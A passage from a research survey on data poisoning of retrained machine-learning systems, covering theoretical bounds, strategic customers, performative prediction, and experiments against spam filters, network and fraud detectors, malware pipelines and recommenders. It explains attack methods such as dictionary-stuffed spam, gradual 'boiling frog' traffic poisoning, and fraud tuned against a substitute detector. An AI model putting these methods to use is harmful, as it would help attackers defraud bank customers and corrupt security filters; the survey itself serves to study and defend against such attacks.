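This ceiling depends on the assumption that the detector learns from every genuine point, even one that now lies outside the accepted region. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption "rather artificial". A real detector would reject such a point, raise a false alarm and learn nothing from it. As the attacker pushes the centre farther, the detector rejects more genuine points, starting with those on the far side that would have pulled the centre back hardest. An attacker who gets far enough can move the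 centre quickly. As with the blocked payments at Stripe, the model's own decisions remove the records that would correct it.

Kloft and Laskov therefore drop the assumption and cap false alarms instead. If the detector starts to reject more than a fraction α of genuine points, the operator restores a safe earlier version and suspends learning. The ceiling on expected displacement becomes

(*v* + α(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − α)).

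If the attacker's share is 5 per cent and the cap is half a per cent, this comes to 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. The cap therefore restores most of the protection that the artificial assumption provided.

How much 0.058 radii matters depends on how far away the target is. Kloft and Laskov measured this distance using 2,950 web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 kinds of malicious request. The malicious requests lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the edge of the accepted region. By the formula, an attacker would need to control between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic to get them accepted. Kloft and Laskov also simulated the attack for one kind of request, using four different shares of the traffic. The attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16, consistent with the formula's prediction of 15.2 per cent.

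Generating 15 per cent of a busy website's traffic would be expensive, but on a server that receives a hundred genuine requests a day, an attacker needs to add only 18. The cap on false alarms works only if operators can tell which alarms are false, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for instance for 24 hours, until operators can estimate the rate reliably. An attacker can also trigger the cap deliberately to stop the detector from learning, which leaves it unable to adapt to real change.

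Both versions of the bound assume that the average of genuine traffic stays the same. If genuine traffic drifts towards the malicious requests on its own, it moves the detector's centre in that direction, and the attacker needs to supply a smaller share of the traffic. The bound is therefore most reliable when genuine traffic is stable, which is also when the detector has least need to forget old data.

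### Timing, and an attacker who adapts

The attacker in these proofs repeats a single move, but against other learners the best record to inject can depend on when it arrives and what the model has already learned. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies classifiers that adjust their weights after every example. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, can stay constant or shrink over time. The attacker may alter a limited number of examples and knows the entire stream in advance, which no ordinary user does.

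Wang and Chaudhuri ran streams of 400 examples from four data sets, including handwritten digits and emails. The best attacks that used the order of the stream did more damage than either an attack designed for a fixed data set or simple label flipping. When only the final classifier mattered and the learning rate was constant or shrank slowly, these attacks concentrated on the end of the stream. When the learning rate shrank quickly, they concentrated on the beginning. Learners with a quickly shrinking rate were also the most vulnerable, and Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that they rely too heavily on a few early examples. They suggest averaging the classifier over many recent steps, but did not test this.

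A system that rarely forgets is hard to move once it has plenty of honest data, but it also retains whatever an attacker supplied at the start. This is why these learners can be vulnerable even though their quickly shrinking learning rate, like a long memory, gives late records little influence. The logarithmic bound assumes that *n* genuine points come first. If there are only ten, moving the centre three radii takes 191 injected points instead of 19,086.

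Experiments like these find strong attacks but cannot rule out stronger ones. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derived a limit that holds even for an attacker who sees every version of the model and chooses each record in response. They describe learning with a general update rule,

θ_*t*+1 = *F*(θ_*t*, *z*_*t*),

where θ_*t* stands for the model's parameters after *t* steps and *z*_*t* for the next record. With probability *v* the record comes from the attacker, and otherwise from genuine data. The attacker can submit anything from a permitted set, for example any record that passes the engineers' filter for outliers.

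Let *h*(θ) be the harm a model with parameters θ causes, such as its error rate on certain customers. Bose and colleagues prove that, for any function λ of the parameters, the long-run average harm is at most the largest value of

*h*(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

over all parameters θ and all records the attacker may submit. Here θ′ is the next version of the model, and E denotes the expected value, given that the next record may be genuine or not. The proof rests on a simple observation. In the long run, λ goes up as much as it goes down, so adding its expected change to the harm leaves the average harm the same, and an average cannot exceed the largest value. Researchers call such a guaranteed limit a certificate. Every choice of λ gives a valid one, but most are uselessly high, so the work lies in finding a λ that makes the limit low.

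A simpler example than those in the paper shows how this works. Suppose a model estimates an average whose true value is 0, and each new record moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards it, so that θ′ = (1 − η)θ + η*z*. The attacker may submit values up to 1 and wants the estimate as high as possible, so *h*(θ) = θ. With λ(θ) = θ/η, every term containing θ cancels, leaving only *vz*, which is at most *v*. An attacker with a share of 5 per cent can therefore raise the estimate by no more than 0.05 on average, however they time their records. Kloft and Laskov's ceiling for the same share is slightly higher, at 0.053, because the region their detector accepts moves with its centre.

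Bose and colleagues used their certificates to choose safer settings and then attacked the resulting models. In one experiment, adding random noise of a carefully chosen shape made a model that estimated the average of 20-dimensional data much more accurate under attack than it was with no defence. In another, linear classifiers learned to tell two kinds of picture apart while an attacker controlled between 1 and 5 per cent of the training data. Three kinds of attack always did less harm than the certified limit. The true worst case lies between the harm done by the strongest attack and that limit, but the experiments cannot show where.

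The researchers also tried the method on human feedback, using HelpSteer, a public collection of chatbot answers scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They trained a simple model on these scores to predict how good an answer was. The certificates showed which combinations of learning rate and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) left the model more open to attack.

That model was just a weighted sum of features that an existing language model had extracted from each question and answer. The general theorem covers any update rule of the form above, but Bose and colleagues found a practical way to calculate the limit only for averages and linear classifiers, and they leave deep learning to future work. The certificate limits only the long-run average harm, so the harm at a particular moment can be greater. Like the earlier bounds, it assumes that genuine data do not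 change. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) is work towards worst-case guarantees against an attacker who knows a model's architecture, data and training settings, but a certificate is useful as a practical defence only if its limit is low enough to prevent serious harm.

### Customers who refuse on purpose

People can distort training data without wanting to harm anybody, because a model trained on it sets the terms they will get next time. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) studied this in online advertising in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*. Websites sell advertising space through automated auctions, many of which have only one bidder. The site's minimum price is then a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The same advertiser may receive thousands of offers a day, so the seller can learn from past acceptances and refusals how much the advertiser will pay.

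A small example shows why the advertiser may refuse a good offer. Suppose a slot is worth 10 to the buyer and the seller asks 8. If the buyer accepts, the price stays at 8, and the buyer gains 2 now and 2 next time. If the buyer refuses, they gain nothing now, but the seller cuts the price to 5 and they gain 5 next time. Let δ be the weight the buyer gives to the next purchase relative to this one. Refusing pays if

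5δ > 2 + 2δ,

that is, if δ is greater than 2/3. If the buyer expects to keep buying indefinitely, and each purchase weighs δ times as much as the one before, a single refusal already pays when δ is greater than 2/5, because the lower price lasts. In the seller's data, the refusal looks like evidence that the slot is worth less than 8.

Economists had already studied such behaviour. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006), a seller meets the same buyer twice. A buyer who values the product highly may refuse a high price to hide this. In some equilibria, a buyer who values it less refuses even a low price to prove that they do. The seller often does best to set a first price from which they learn nothing about the buyer, and may even set it below the lowest value the buyer could place on the product, so that nobody has a reason to refuse.

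Amin and colleagues asked how much revenue a learning seller loses. They measure the loss by strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a buyer who accepted every price up to their true value. Algorithm designers usually measure regret against the best fixed price in hindsight, which is misleading when the buyer is strategic. If a buyer who values the slot at 10 refuses every price above 1, the best fixed price in hindsight is 1, and a seller who learns to charge 1 has almost no regret by the usual measure.

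Their first algorithm starts with the highest possible price and multiplies it by a fixed factor after every refusal. The cut from 8 to 5 corresponds to a factor of 0.625. For *T* offers, they set the factor to √*T*/(1 + √*T*), so with 10,000 offers each refusal lowers the price by only about 1 per cent. The buyer must then give up many purchases to get a substantial discount. Let *S* be the sum of the weights the buyer gives to all the purchases, 1 + δ + δ² and so on, which is just under 10 if δ is 0.9. If the slot's value to the buyer never changes, the seller's strategic regret grows no faster than *S*√*T*. For example, if that value is half the starting price and *S* is 10, then under the paper's bound the seller could lose up to 41 per cent of the attainable revenue over 10,000 offers, but only about 4 per cent over a million.

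This works only if buyers discount the future. Amin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm the seller uses, some buyer causes strategic regret of at least *S*/12 when prices range from 0 to 1. If a buyer cares as much about the last purchase as about the first, *S* equals *T*, the number of offers, so the loss grows in proportion to *T* and the seller never learns to avoid it. The seller could find out what the slot is worth by posting random prices, since a buyer has no reason to refuse a good offer if refusing doesn't affect later prices. But once the seller uses this knowledge to set prices, the buyer has a reason to distort it by refusing good offers.

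For buyers whose valuation varies from one offer to the next, Amin and colleagues propose alternating between two kinds of round. In exploration rounds, the seller tries all the prices and records the answers. In the rounds that follow, the seller charges whichever price earned most and ignores the answers when setting later prices, so the buyer has no reason to lie in those rounds. In effect, this is a selection rule that admits only exploration rounds to the training data. With longer exploration, the buyer loses more by lying, because the buyer has to turn down more good offers before a lower price takes effect.

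The incentive depends on the seller applying what it learns from a buyer to that same buyer, so, as Amin and colleagues note, it disappears if a new buyer arrives every time. The shop's model pools everyone who places a given type of order, so a resident who orders twice a year would gain almost nothing by cancelling to influence it, unless many residents coordinated. Large, frequent customers have the strongest reason to distort what a model learns, and if the model learns about each customer separately, they also supply most of the evidence about themselves.

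### Retraining with no attacker present

The upper limits on the effect of injected data all assume that genuine data do not react to the model. In a feedback loop they do react, and retraining may then never settle, even if everyone is honest. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when it does settle. Its main example is a lender whose higher interest rates make default more likely. Each version of the model influences the data that follow, and retraining picks the version with the lowest average error on those data. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

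One of their examples has a single parameter, θ. Each person has a feature *x* that is either −1 or +1, and the model predicts an outcome with probability 1/2 + θ*x*. The true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)*x*, where μ is the real effect of the feature and ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. Each retraining changes θ to μ + εθ. If μ is 0.2, ε is 0.25 and θ starts at 0, its next values are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625. Each retraining removes three-quarters of the remaining distance to the limit, which is μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267.

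In the general theorem, ε measures how much the data change when the model's parameters change. Training minimises an error; γ measures how sharply that error curves around its lowest point, and β measures how abruptly its slope can change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each retraining multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

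The theorem holds for any starting point, including a model that an attacker has altered. Once the false records are out of the training data, the effect of a single push shrinks with every retraining. In the one-parameter example, a quarter of it remains after one retraining and a sixteenth after two. If false records instead add 0.03 to θ at every retraining, the feedback loop amplifies this to a lasting shift of 0.04, and the model settles at 0.307 instead of 0.267. It converges as smoothly as it would without the attack, so a model whose parameters have stopped changing may still be manipulated.

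The lender in Valdrighi and colleagues' example does not meet the theorem's conditions, because a tiny change in its model can remove most applicants from its data. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is not met. Their simplest case has no stable model. In the shop's version of this case, everyone would cancel when the model predicts few cancellations, because the shop then allows payment on delivery, and nobody would cancel when it predicts many. The predictions would swing between the extremes at every retraining, and engineers could easily mistake this for an attack or for concept drift.

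A stable model is not necessarily the best one either. In the one-parameter example, the average error is lowest at θ = 0.4, because a stronger prediction makes the outcome more predictable. Retraining stops at 0.267 because each version only fits the data the previous one produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, the distance between a stable model and the best one is at most proportional to ε, so the two are close when people react weakly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produces. To find out whether it is the best, they would have to compare it with every other possible model, testing each on the data that model would produce.

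The theorem is hard to apply to a deployed system because engineers rarely know ε. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on real credit records, but used a formula to simulate how applicants would respond. The guarantee for finite samples requires ε to be less than half the limit in the basic theorem, and the number of records needed at each retraining grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

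*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier versions of the model as well as the latest one. Retraining this way also converged faster in the paper's experiments.

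## Experiments on spam, intrusion, fraud and malware detectors

The proofs cover learners simple enough to analyse with a formula. For detectors that combine dozens or thousands of attributes, researchers run the attack instead. They add an attacker's records to recorded data, train the detector on the mixture and count its mistakes.

### Spam that makes a filter block legitimate mail

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) reports attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The paper assumes that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for instance weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but cannot choose its headers, and the organisation correctly labels everything the attacker sends as spam. The attacker wants the filter to block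 legitimate mail, either so much of it that people switch the filter off or only particular messages, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

SpamBayes scores each word by how typical it is of spam. If a word occurs in a fraction *s* of the spam and a fraction *h* of the legitimate messages in the training set, its score is

*s*/(*s* + *h*),

apart from a correction that matters mainly for rare words. For each new message, the filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words.

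Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a colleague's surname occurs in ten of the legitimate messages and none of the spam. Its score is close to 0. If the attacker sends 101 messages that all contain the surname, *s* rises to 101/5,101 and the score to 0.91, so the surname becomes strong evidence of spam. If those messages also contain a more common word, found in 100 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages, its score rises from 0.05 to 0.51. SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, so this word no longer counts as evidence that a message is legitimate.

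An attacker who doesn't know which words the staff's correspondents use can put tens of thousands of words into every message. Nelson and colleagues tested this with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of real mail. They added 101 messages, or 1 per cent, each containing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. After retraining, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate messages. An English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

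The attacker supplied 1 per cent of the messages but a far larger share of the text. When attack messages made up 2 per cent of the total, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Anyone who checked the length of training messages would probably have noticed, but Nelson and colleagues left this check out of their experiment.

An attacker needs far fewer words to block one particular message. The researchers chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and let the attacker guess some of the words in each. With 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30 per cent of the words changed the filter's classification of 60 per cent of the targets. The scores of the guessed words typically rose a lot, while those of the other words fell only slightly. As in Kästner's example of the flagged images, the target never appears in the training data. An attacker who can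 guess roughly what a message such as a bid will contain can therefore train the filter to block it before anyone has written it.

### Slow poisoning of a network-traffic detector

Getting something past a detector can be harder than making the detector block too much, because operators may remove whatever it flags before they retrain it. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied this problem on a computer network's backbone. The detector measures traffic volume on every link. Volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few patterns that account for most of this variation. The detector treats these patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic does not fit them.

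The attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic along one path through the network. In the week before, they send uneven amounts of extra traffic along the same path. PCA finds the patterns of greatest variation in the traffic, so the uneven traffic pulls one of these patterns towards that path. After retraining, the flood looks more like normal variation.

The researchers simulated this with recorded traffic from Abilene, a network with 12 nodes. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. It missed 24 per cent if the attacker could see the traffic entering at their own node and added more when that traffic was already heavy. This raised traffic on the links along the path by an average of 10 per cent. The team's longer paper, *ANTIDOTE* (2009), also tested an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. With the same 10 per cent increase, the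 detector then missed 38 per cent of floods. The researchers call this attacker unrealistic and included them to find the limits of the method.

In a "Boiling Frog" attack, the attacker starts with very little extra traffic and increases it every week. When the volume grew by 5 per cent a week for three weeks, half of the floods went undetected.

Each step escapes notice because the detector compares new traffic with a model that the previous steps have already shifted. The operator retrains the detector from scratch every week on a single week of traffic, but uses the old detector to decide which traffic to remove from the new training data. Any attack traffic the old detector misses stays in, so the attacker's influence passes from one version to the next even after the original records are gone. Kloft and Laskov's attacker exploited the same weakness by placing each point at the edge of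 the region the detector currently accepted.

Real traffic also changes from week to week, so operators may not find a small change suspicious. The six months of Abilene data changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore tested the slow attack on synthetic traffic, modelled on one real week and without any lasting trend. They argue that stable traffic is easier for the detector, so a successful attack there is strong evidence of a flaw. However, the test cannot show how much a slow attack would add to the detector's errors when real changes in traffic already make it unreliable.

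### Frauds that enter the training set as legitimate

The removal of flagged records matters even more in bank fraud, where a flag can end the attack. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates an attacker who has infected customers' devices or stolen their login details. The attacker can watch the victims' transfers and send money in their name, choosing the amount, timing and number of transfers, but the bank's detector sets the labels. If the detector flags a transfer, the bank freezes the account and the attacker loses that victim. Otherwise, the transfer enters the training set as legitimate. The retrained model may then accept similar transfers more readily, and the attacker tries larger amounts.

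Paladini and colleagues used two sets of records from the same Italian bank. They trained and ran the bank's models on 475,767 transfers by 58,508 customers, made between October 2014 and February 2015. The attacker had an older set of 588,211 transfers by 53,823 customers. About 1 per cent of the transfers in each set were frauds, most of which the researchers generated artificially because they had few real ones.

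The attacker uses the older records to train a substitute for the bank's detector. Before each theft, they choose an amount and a time that fit the victim's habits and test the transfer on the substitute. If the substitute classifies it as fraud, they lower the amount and test it again, giving up if the theft is no longer worthwhile. Without access to the bank's model, the attacker had to discard about nine in ten of the transfers they devised.

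The simulations covered two months and thirty randomly chosen victims. The bank retrained its model every week or every two weeks. The researchers tried six kinds of model and three attack strategies, from cautious to greedy, and averaged three runs for each combination. They also tested three levels of attacker knowledge. At the lowest level, the attacker knew nothing about the detector and had only some of the victims' past transfers. At the middle level, the attacker also knew which attributes the detector used and when the bank retrained it. At the highest level, the attacker knew everything, including the model and its training data. The ranges below cover all models and strategies with retraining every two weeks.

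| What the attacker knew about the detector | Victims protected by the bank | Submitted frauds that the bank accepted | Average total stolen, in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54–91% | 49–83% | 41,995–349,876 |
| Attributes and retraining schedule | 53–90% | 52–82% | 50,892–388,342 |
| Everything | 0% | 100% | 213,026–1,029,231 |

The paper summarises the detection rate for the two lower levels as 55 to 91 per cent. This is the share of victims against whom the bank caught at least one fraud, however much the attacker had already taken, so high detection rates can go with large losses. An attacker with limited knowledge stole an average of between about 1,400 and 12,900 euros per victim.

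The amount stolen depended heavily on the bank's model. With limited knowledge, the attacker never took more than 105,473 euros from a bank that used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but took at least 188,065 from one that used logistic regression, which adds up weighted attributes. Knowing the attributes and the schedule did not consistently help the attacker. Against one of the other models, a greedy attacker with this knowledge stole 190,480 euros, while one who knew nothing stole 264,530. With only three runs per combination, differences of this size may reflect which victims the simulation happened to choose.

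### How much of the loss came from retraining

Much of the attacker's success comes from evasion, so these sums do not measure the effect of poisoning alone. When the attacker commits their first frauds, the model has not yet learned from any of their transfers, so any that get through do so because of the disguise. The disguise was effective, since the six models caught between 90 and 94 per cent of ordinary frauds in the test data, but an attacker with limited knowledge got 49 to 83 per cent of theirs accepted over the course of the attack.

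Accepted frauds also change the victim's account history. The detector judges a transfer partly by comparing it with the customer's earlier ones, for example using the total sent in the past seven days. An accepted fraud counts towards such figures immediately, so the next large transfer can look less unusual even before the bank retrains the model. This effect comes from stored data, which ordinary programs also keep. Poisoning through retraining is the separate effect in which mislabelled frauds alter the model's parameters.

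Paladini and colleagues report no simulation in which the bank never retrained, so their results only hint at how much this last effect contributes. When the attacker had limited knowledge, accepted frauds made up between 0.011 and 0.024 per cent of all transfers, or roughly 55 to 114 records, while the data contained nearly 5,000 correctly labelled frauds. So few records may hardly change a model that serves 58,000 customers, although they could still matter if few other records resemble them.

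The retraining schedule made no substantial difference in most cases, which also suggests that retraining was not the main cause of the losses. The exception was a neural network facing an attacker with complete knowledge. Losses there were between 728,843 and 913,697 euros with weekly retraining, compared with 461,355 to 555,422 euros when retraining took place every two weeks. But the attacker tries to steal more after each retraining, and a weekly schedule gives them twice as many chances to do so.

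When the attacker had limited knowledge, the amount stolen grew by an average of between 21 and 128 per cent a week. The attacker had planned to increase the thefts anyway, so this growth does not by itself show that the model became more lenient. The stolen sums sometimes grew faster when a countermeasure had blocked most of the first attempts. Paladini and colleagues suggest that the few successful frauds had by then poisoned the model. Another explanation is that the remaining victims were the easiest to imitate, in which case later frauds would have succeeded against an unchanged model too.

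The simulation also favours the attacker by assuming that for two months no customer notices missing money and complains, so the bank protects a victim only when its detector flags a fraud. Paladini and colleagues defend this by saying that bank staff usually review only flagged transfers. But a complaint would stop the thefts from that account and could also correct the label. If the bank waited for complaints before training on recent transfers, as Stripe waits sixty days for disputes, many of these frauds would be labelled correctly or left out of the training set. However, the model would then learn about new kinds of fraud two months late.

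Results also depend heavily on how well researchers design the attack. In a master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2022), Ventura gave the attacker control over more attributes of each transfer and combined several models into the substitute. There were 15 victims, and attacks lasted up to eight weeks. When the attacker had partial knowledge of the system, the detection rate was between 0 and 50 per cent, well below the rates in the 2023 paper. With complete knowledge and a cautious strategy, the attacker stole between 975,000 and more than 2.5 million euros through transfers within Italy, but only 70,000 to 175,000 through transfers abroad, which look more suspicious. The largest sum is more than 166,000 euros per victim. These figures estimate what a detector would let through, and real accounts might hold much less.

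### Malware in an automated feed

Security companies receive too many new malicious programs to examine by hand, so they collect files automatically and retrain their detectors on them. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) tested what happens when disguised malware enters this training data labelled "harmless". The attacker knows how the company turns files into attributes and has public data, but has no access to the company's model or private training set. The attacker disguises the malware by adding parts of harmless Windows programs to it, without changing what it does.

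The detector identified 94.7 per cent of malicious files before the attack and 86.0 per cent after one retraining on data that included 2.85 per cent mislabelled malware. Performance stayed stable when the disguised files were correctly labelled. The disguise therefore did damage only by getting files mislabelled.

Poisoning the training data with more heavily altered files did less harm, even though there were more of them. They made up between 5.2 and 6.7 per cent of the data, but the detector still recognised about 93 per cent of malware. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that lightly altered files lie closer to the boundary between harmless and malicious, where a wrong label has more influence.

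Some of the damage may also have come from a change in the threshold above which the detector calls a file malicious. The threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.79, and the rate of false alarms fell from 3.2 to 0.9 per cent. A standard measure of how well the model ranks malicious files above harmless ones stayed at 0.992 when rounded, so the poisoned model could still tell the two kinds apart almost as well as before. One likely reason for the higher threshold is that the researchers tuned the detector to raise few false alarms. Malware labelled "harmless" looks like a false alarm whenever the model gives it a high score, and raising the threshold removes these apparent errors. If so, setting the threshold on trusted files would undo much of the damage.

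The researchers assigned the wrong labels themselves, so the experiment measures the harm that mislabelled files do, but not how easily an attacker can get files mislabelled. The lightest alterations did the most damage, but they fooled the attacker's own substitute model in only 2.9 per cent of cases. The study also covers only one round of retraining, on a reduced set of 12,500 files, so it cannot show whether the effect would build up over several rounds.

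### Detectors that learn continuously

Some detectors update themselves as records arrive instead of waiting for scheduled retraining. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested five such detectors on recorded traffic from networks of connected devices. One attack gave randomly selected training records the wrong label. Another kept the labels but randomly shifted every attribute of the selected records by up to 10 per cent of its range. They report results for attacks on 40 per cent and on all of the training records, far more than an outsider could normally alter.

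With 40 per cent false labels, two of the learners kept their accuracy of 94.2 per cent. Their results on clean data suggest that they did so by giving every record the more common label, not by resisting the false labels. All their scores match those of a program that does this, which would be right 94.2 per cent of the time but would never identify a record of the rarer kind. After 40 per cent of the labels have changed, the originally more common label still accounts for 59 per cent of them, so the program's answer stays the same. If every label changes, its answer reverses and its accuracy drops to 5.8 per cent, as happened to both learners.

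A learner called Leveraging Bagging is more informative because its results on clean data show that it had learned to recognise some of the rarer records. With 40 per cent false labels, its accuracy fell from 89.8 to 19.1 per cent. The results for shifted attributes are erratic. Leveraging Bagging's accuracy fell to 60.7 per cent when the attack affected 40 per cent of records but reached 94.2 per cent when it affected all of them, and another learner improved under attack. Chance may explain these reversals, because the experiment used only one data set and Nwokoye and colleagues leave repeated runs and significance tests to future work.

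The researchers also ran programs that raise an alarm when a model's errors suggest concept drift. For one of the learners that appeared robust, the most sensitive of these programs raised 13 alarms on clean data, 13 when 40 per cent of the labels were false and 10 when all were false. An operator could not have told the attack from normal operation by the number of alarms alone. The researchers caution against treating a drift alarm as proof of poisoning.

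### Comparing the designs

The main numerical results of these experiments are hard to compare because the experiments differ greatly in who sets the labels, how often the model retrains and what the attacker knows.

| Detector | Who sets the label | Retraining in the test | Attacker's knowledge | Size of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | The organisation, correctly | Once | Common words, or part of the target message | 1% of messages for the general attack |
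| Network traffic | Nobody, but the operator removes what the detector flags | Once, or weekly in the slow attack | Usually the traffic at one node | 10% extra traffic on the path in the one-week attack |
| Bank transfers | The bank, following its detector | Every one or two weeks for two months | None, partial or complete | 0.01–0.02% of transfers with limited knowledge |
| Malware | The researchers, wrongly | Once | The attributes and public data | 2.85–6.7% of training files |
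| Device traffic | The researchers, at random in the label attack | Continuous | None needed | 40% or 100% of training records |

The slow attack on network traffic and the bank simulation are the closest tests of a feedback loop, because only they let the detector's own mistakes determine what it learns next. In the malware and device experiments, the wrong labels are part of the set-up, so the results show what happens after an attacker has already managed to get data mislabelled. The spam experiment shows that correct labels are not enough to protect a system, because the attacker can choose what else a correctly labelled message contains.

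The percentages also measure different things. One per cent of messages can contain more text than the rest combined, and a hundred bank transfers tailored to thirty customers may influence how a model treats those customers more than thousands of random transfers would. Engineers would therefore learn little about one of these systems from a safe limit on the attacker's share in another.

Keeping the attributes and the retraining schedule secret seems to have protected the bank very little, while keeping the model and its data secret mattered a great deal. The first result may be partly because the attacker's substitute model was unusually good, since Paladini and colleagues trained it on records from the same bank. An attacker with records from another bank, or none, might gain more from learning which attributes the detector uses.

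### Why stored data cannot settle the question

All five sets of experiments replay stored records or use synthetic data based on them, so the people behind those records cannot react to the simulated attack. In a real organisation, someone who misses an important email may phone the sender, find the message in the spam folder and correct its label. A network operator may investigate a path that becomes busier every week. Such reactions could end an attack early or add correct labels, but a researcher can include them only by guessing how people would behave.

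Missing outcomes are a problem here too. If a poisoned fraud model blocked a genuine transfer, the customer might try again, split the payment or move to another bank, any of which would change the next training set. The problem gets worse the longer a simulation runs, because the simulated model's decisions diverge further from the ones that produced the data.

A researcher can easily insert a record into a file, whereas a real attacker has to get it through the rest of the system. Nelson and colleagues point out that SpamAssassin, another filter, uses its learned component as only one part of a broader strategy. Someone attacking the bank would need to keep control of thirty accounts for weeks and find somewhere to send the money. Simulations can't estimate how many people would go to that much trouble, although some spammers have made the effort to try to retrain Gmail's filter.

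Simulations can also underestimate the danger. The attackers in these experiments follow rules fixed by the researchers, while a real attacker can change tactics after every failure. Ventura's lower detection rates came from a better-designed attack, and a criminal with more time and money than a student might improve the attack further.

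## Experiments on recommendation systems and coordinated users

A recommendation system chooses the songs, products or videos that each user sees, and it learns almost entirely from what users do. Engineers have no outside fact to check a click against, whereas a bank can eventually check a label against a customer's complaint. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes explicit feedback, such as star ratings, from implicit feedback, such as purchases and views, and focuses on implicit feedback because it is so common in practice.

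The training data usually form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell contains 1 if the user chose the item and 0 if nothing is known. The system's recommendations influence which cells become 1, because people mostly choose from what they see. Unless the platform also records what it displayed, the table has the same 0 for a user who ignored an item as for one who never saw it. If someone pushes an item into the recommendations, it can therefore gain 1s from users who choose it, while the data may not show that other users saw it and weren't interested.

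### Linking an item to a popular one

The simplest recommenders count how often the same person visits two items, which is called a joint visit. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, showed that fake joint visits can manipulate these systems. Suppose a shop's page for a popular kettle displays the five products that have the most joint visits with it, and the fifth has 40. Someone who uses 41 accounts to view both the kettle and an unknown toaster gets the toaster displayed on the kettle's page. If the same accounts had viewed only the toaster, it would not have appeared there.

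Models that do not count pairs directly can learn the same link. Matrix factorisation describes every user and every item by a short list of numbers. To predict a user's interest in an item, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions are high where the table contains a 1. An account that chose both the kettle and the toaster pulls the numbers of both products towards its own, and so towards each other. The model then predicts more interest in the toaster among genuine customers who like the kettle.

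A shilling attack uses fake profiles to promote or demote an item. According to Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts amounting to more than 1 per cent of a platform's users, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million. Their attack needs fewer because it promotes the target item together with a "trigger" item. The attacker finds a trigger that is easy to promote to the intended audience, then creates accounts that choose both items. The attacker trains a substitute model on part of the platform's data to find the trigger and fill in the rest of each profile.

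In the main test, Mao and colleagues used records of 21,965 Amazon customers and 20,679 books, and gave the attacker half of the customers' records. Without an attack, the target book appeared in nobody's top 20 recommendations. After the researchers added ten fake accounts and retrained the model, it appeared in the top 20 for 1.14 per cent of a targeted group of customers with similar tastes. When the attacker targeted randomly chosen customers instead, the figure was 0.40 per cent. An older attack that promoted the book directly with ten accounts had no effect in either case.

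The gain is small in absolute terms. The researchers had divided the customers into ten groups, so the book reached at most about 25 people in a group of average size. The advantage over the direct attack also varies. In another test on the same data and model, again with randomly chosen customers, the direct attack reached 0.31 per cent and the indirect one 0.74 per cent. On a set of film ratings by 6,040 people, three fake accounts raised the target's share from 5.36 to 6.51 per cent. However, the share without any attack was 5.82 per cent in the other round of experiments, so chance may explain part of that rise.

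*Spattack* (2025) criticises many earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker has all or much of the platform's interaction data. Mao and colleagues' attacker needs only part of it, which public data sets can sometimes supply, though the researchers expect the attack to work less well with data from an unrelated platform. They left out the cost of creating accounts and platforms' checks for bots. If all the fake accounts contain the same unusual pair of items, that pattern could help a platform detect them. When only 30 per cent of the fake accounts contained both items, they were harder for a simple detector to spot, but the target's share fell from 0.74 to 0.40 per cent.

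### When the accounts belong to real people

Real users can also agree to change their data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies how large such a group has to be to influence a model. In the paper's model, a firm trains a classifier on everyone's records, and a randomly chosen fraction α of these people forms the group. Its members add an agreed signal to their records, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and attach the label they want the classifier to associate with it. The group's success is measured by how often the trained classifier gives this label to people whose records carry the signal.

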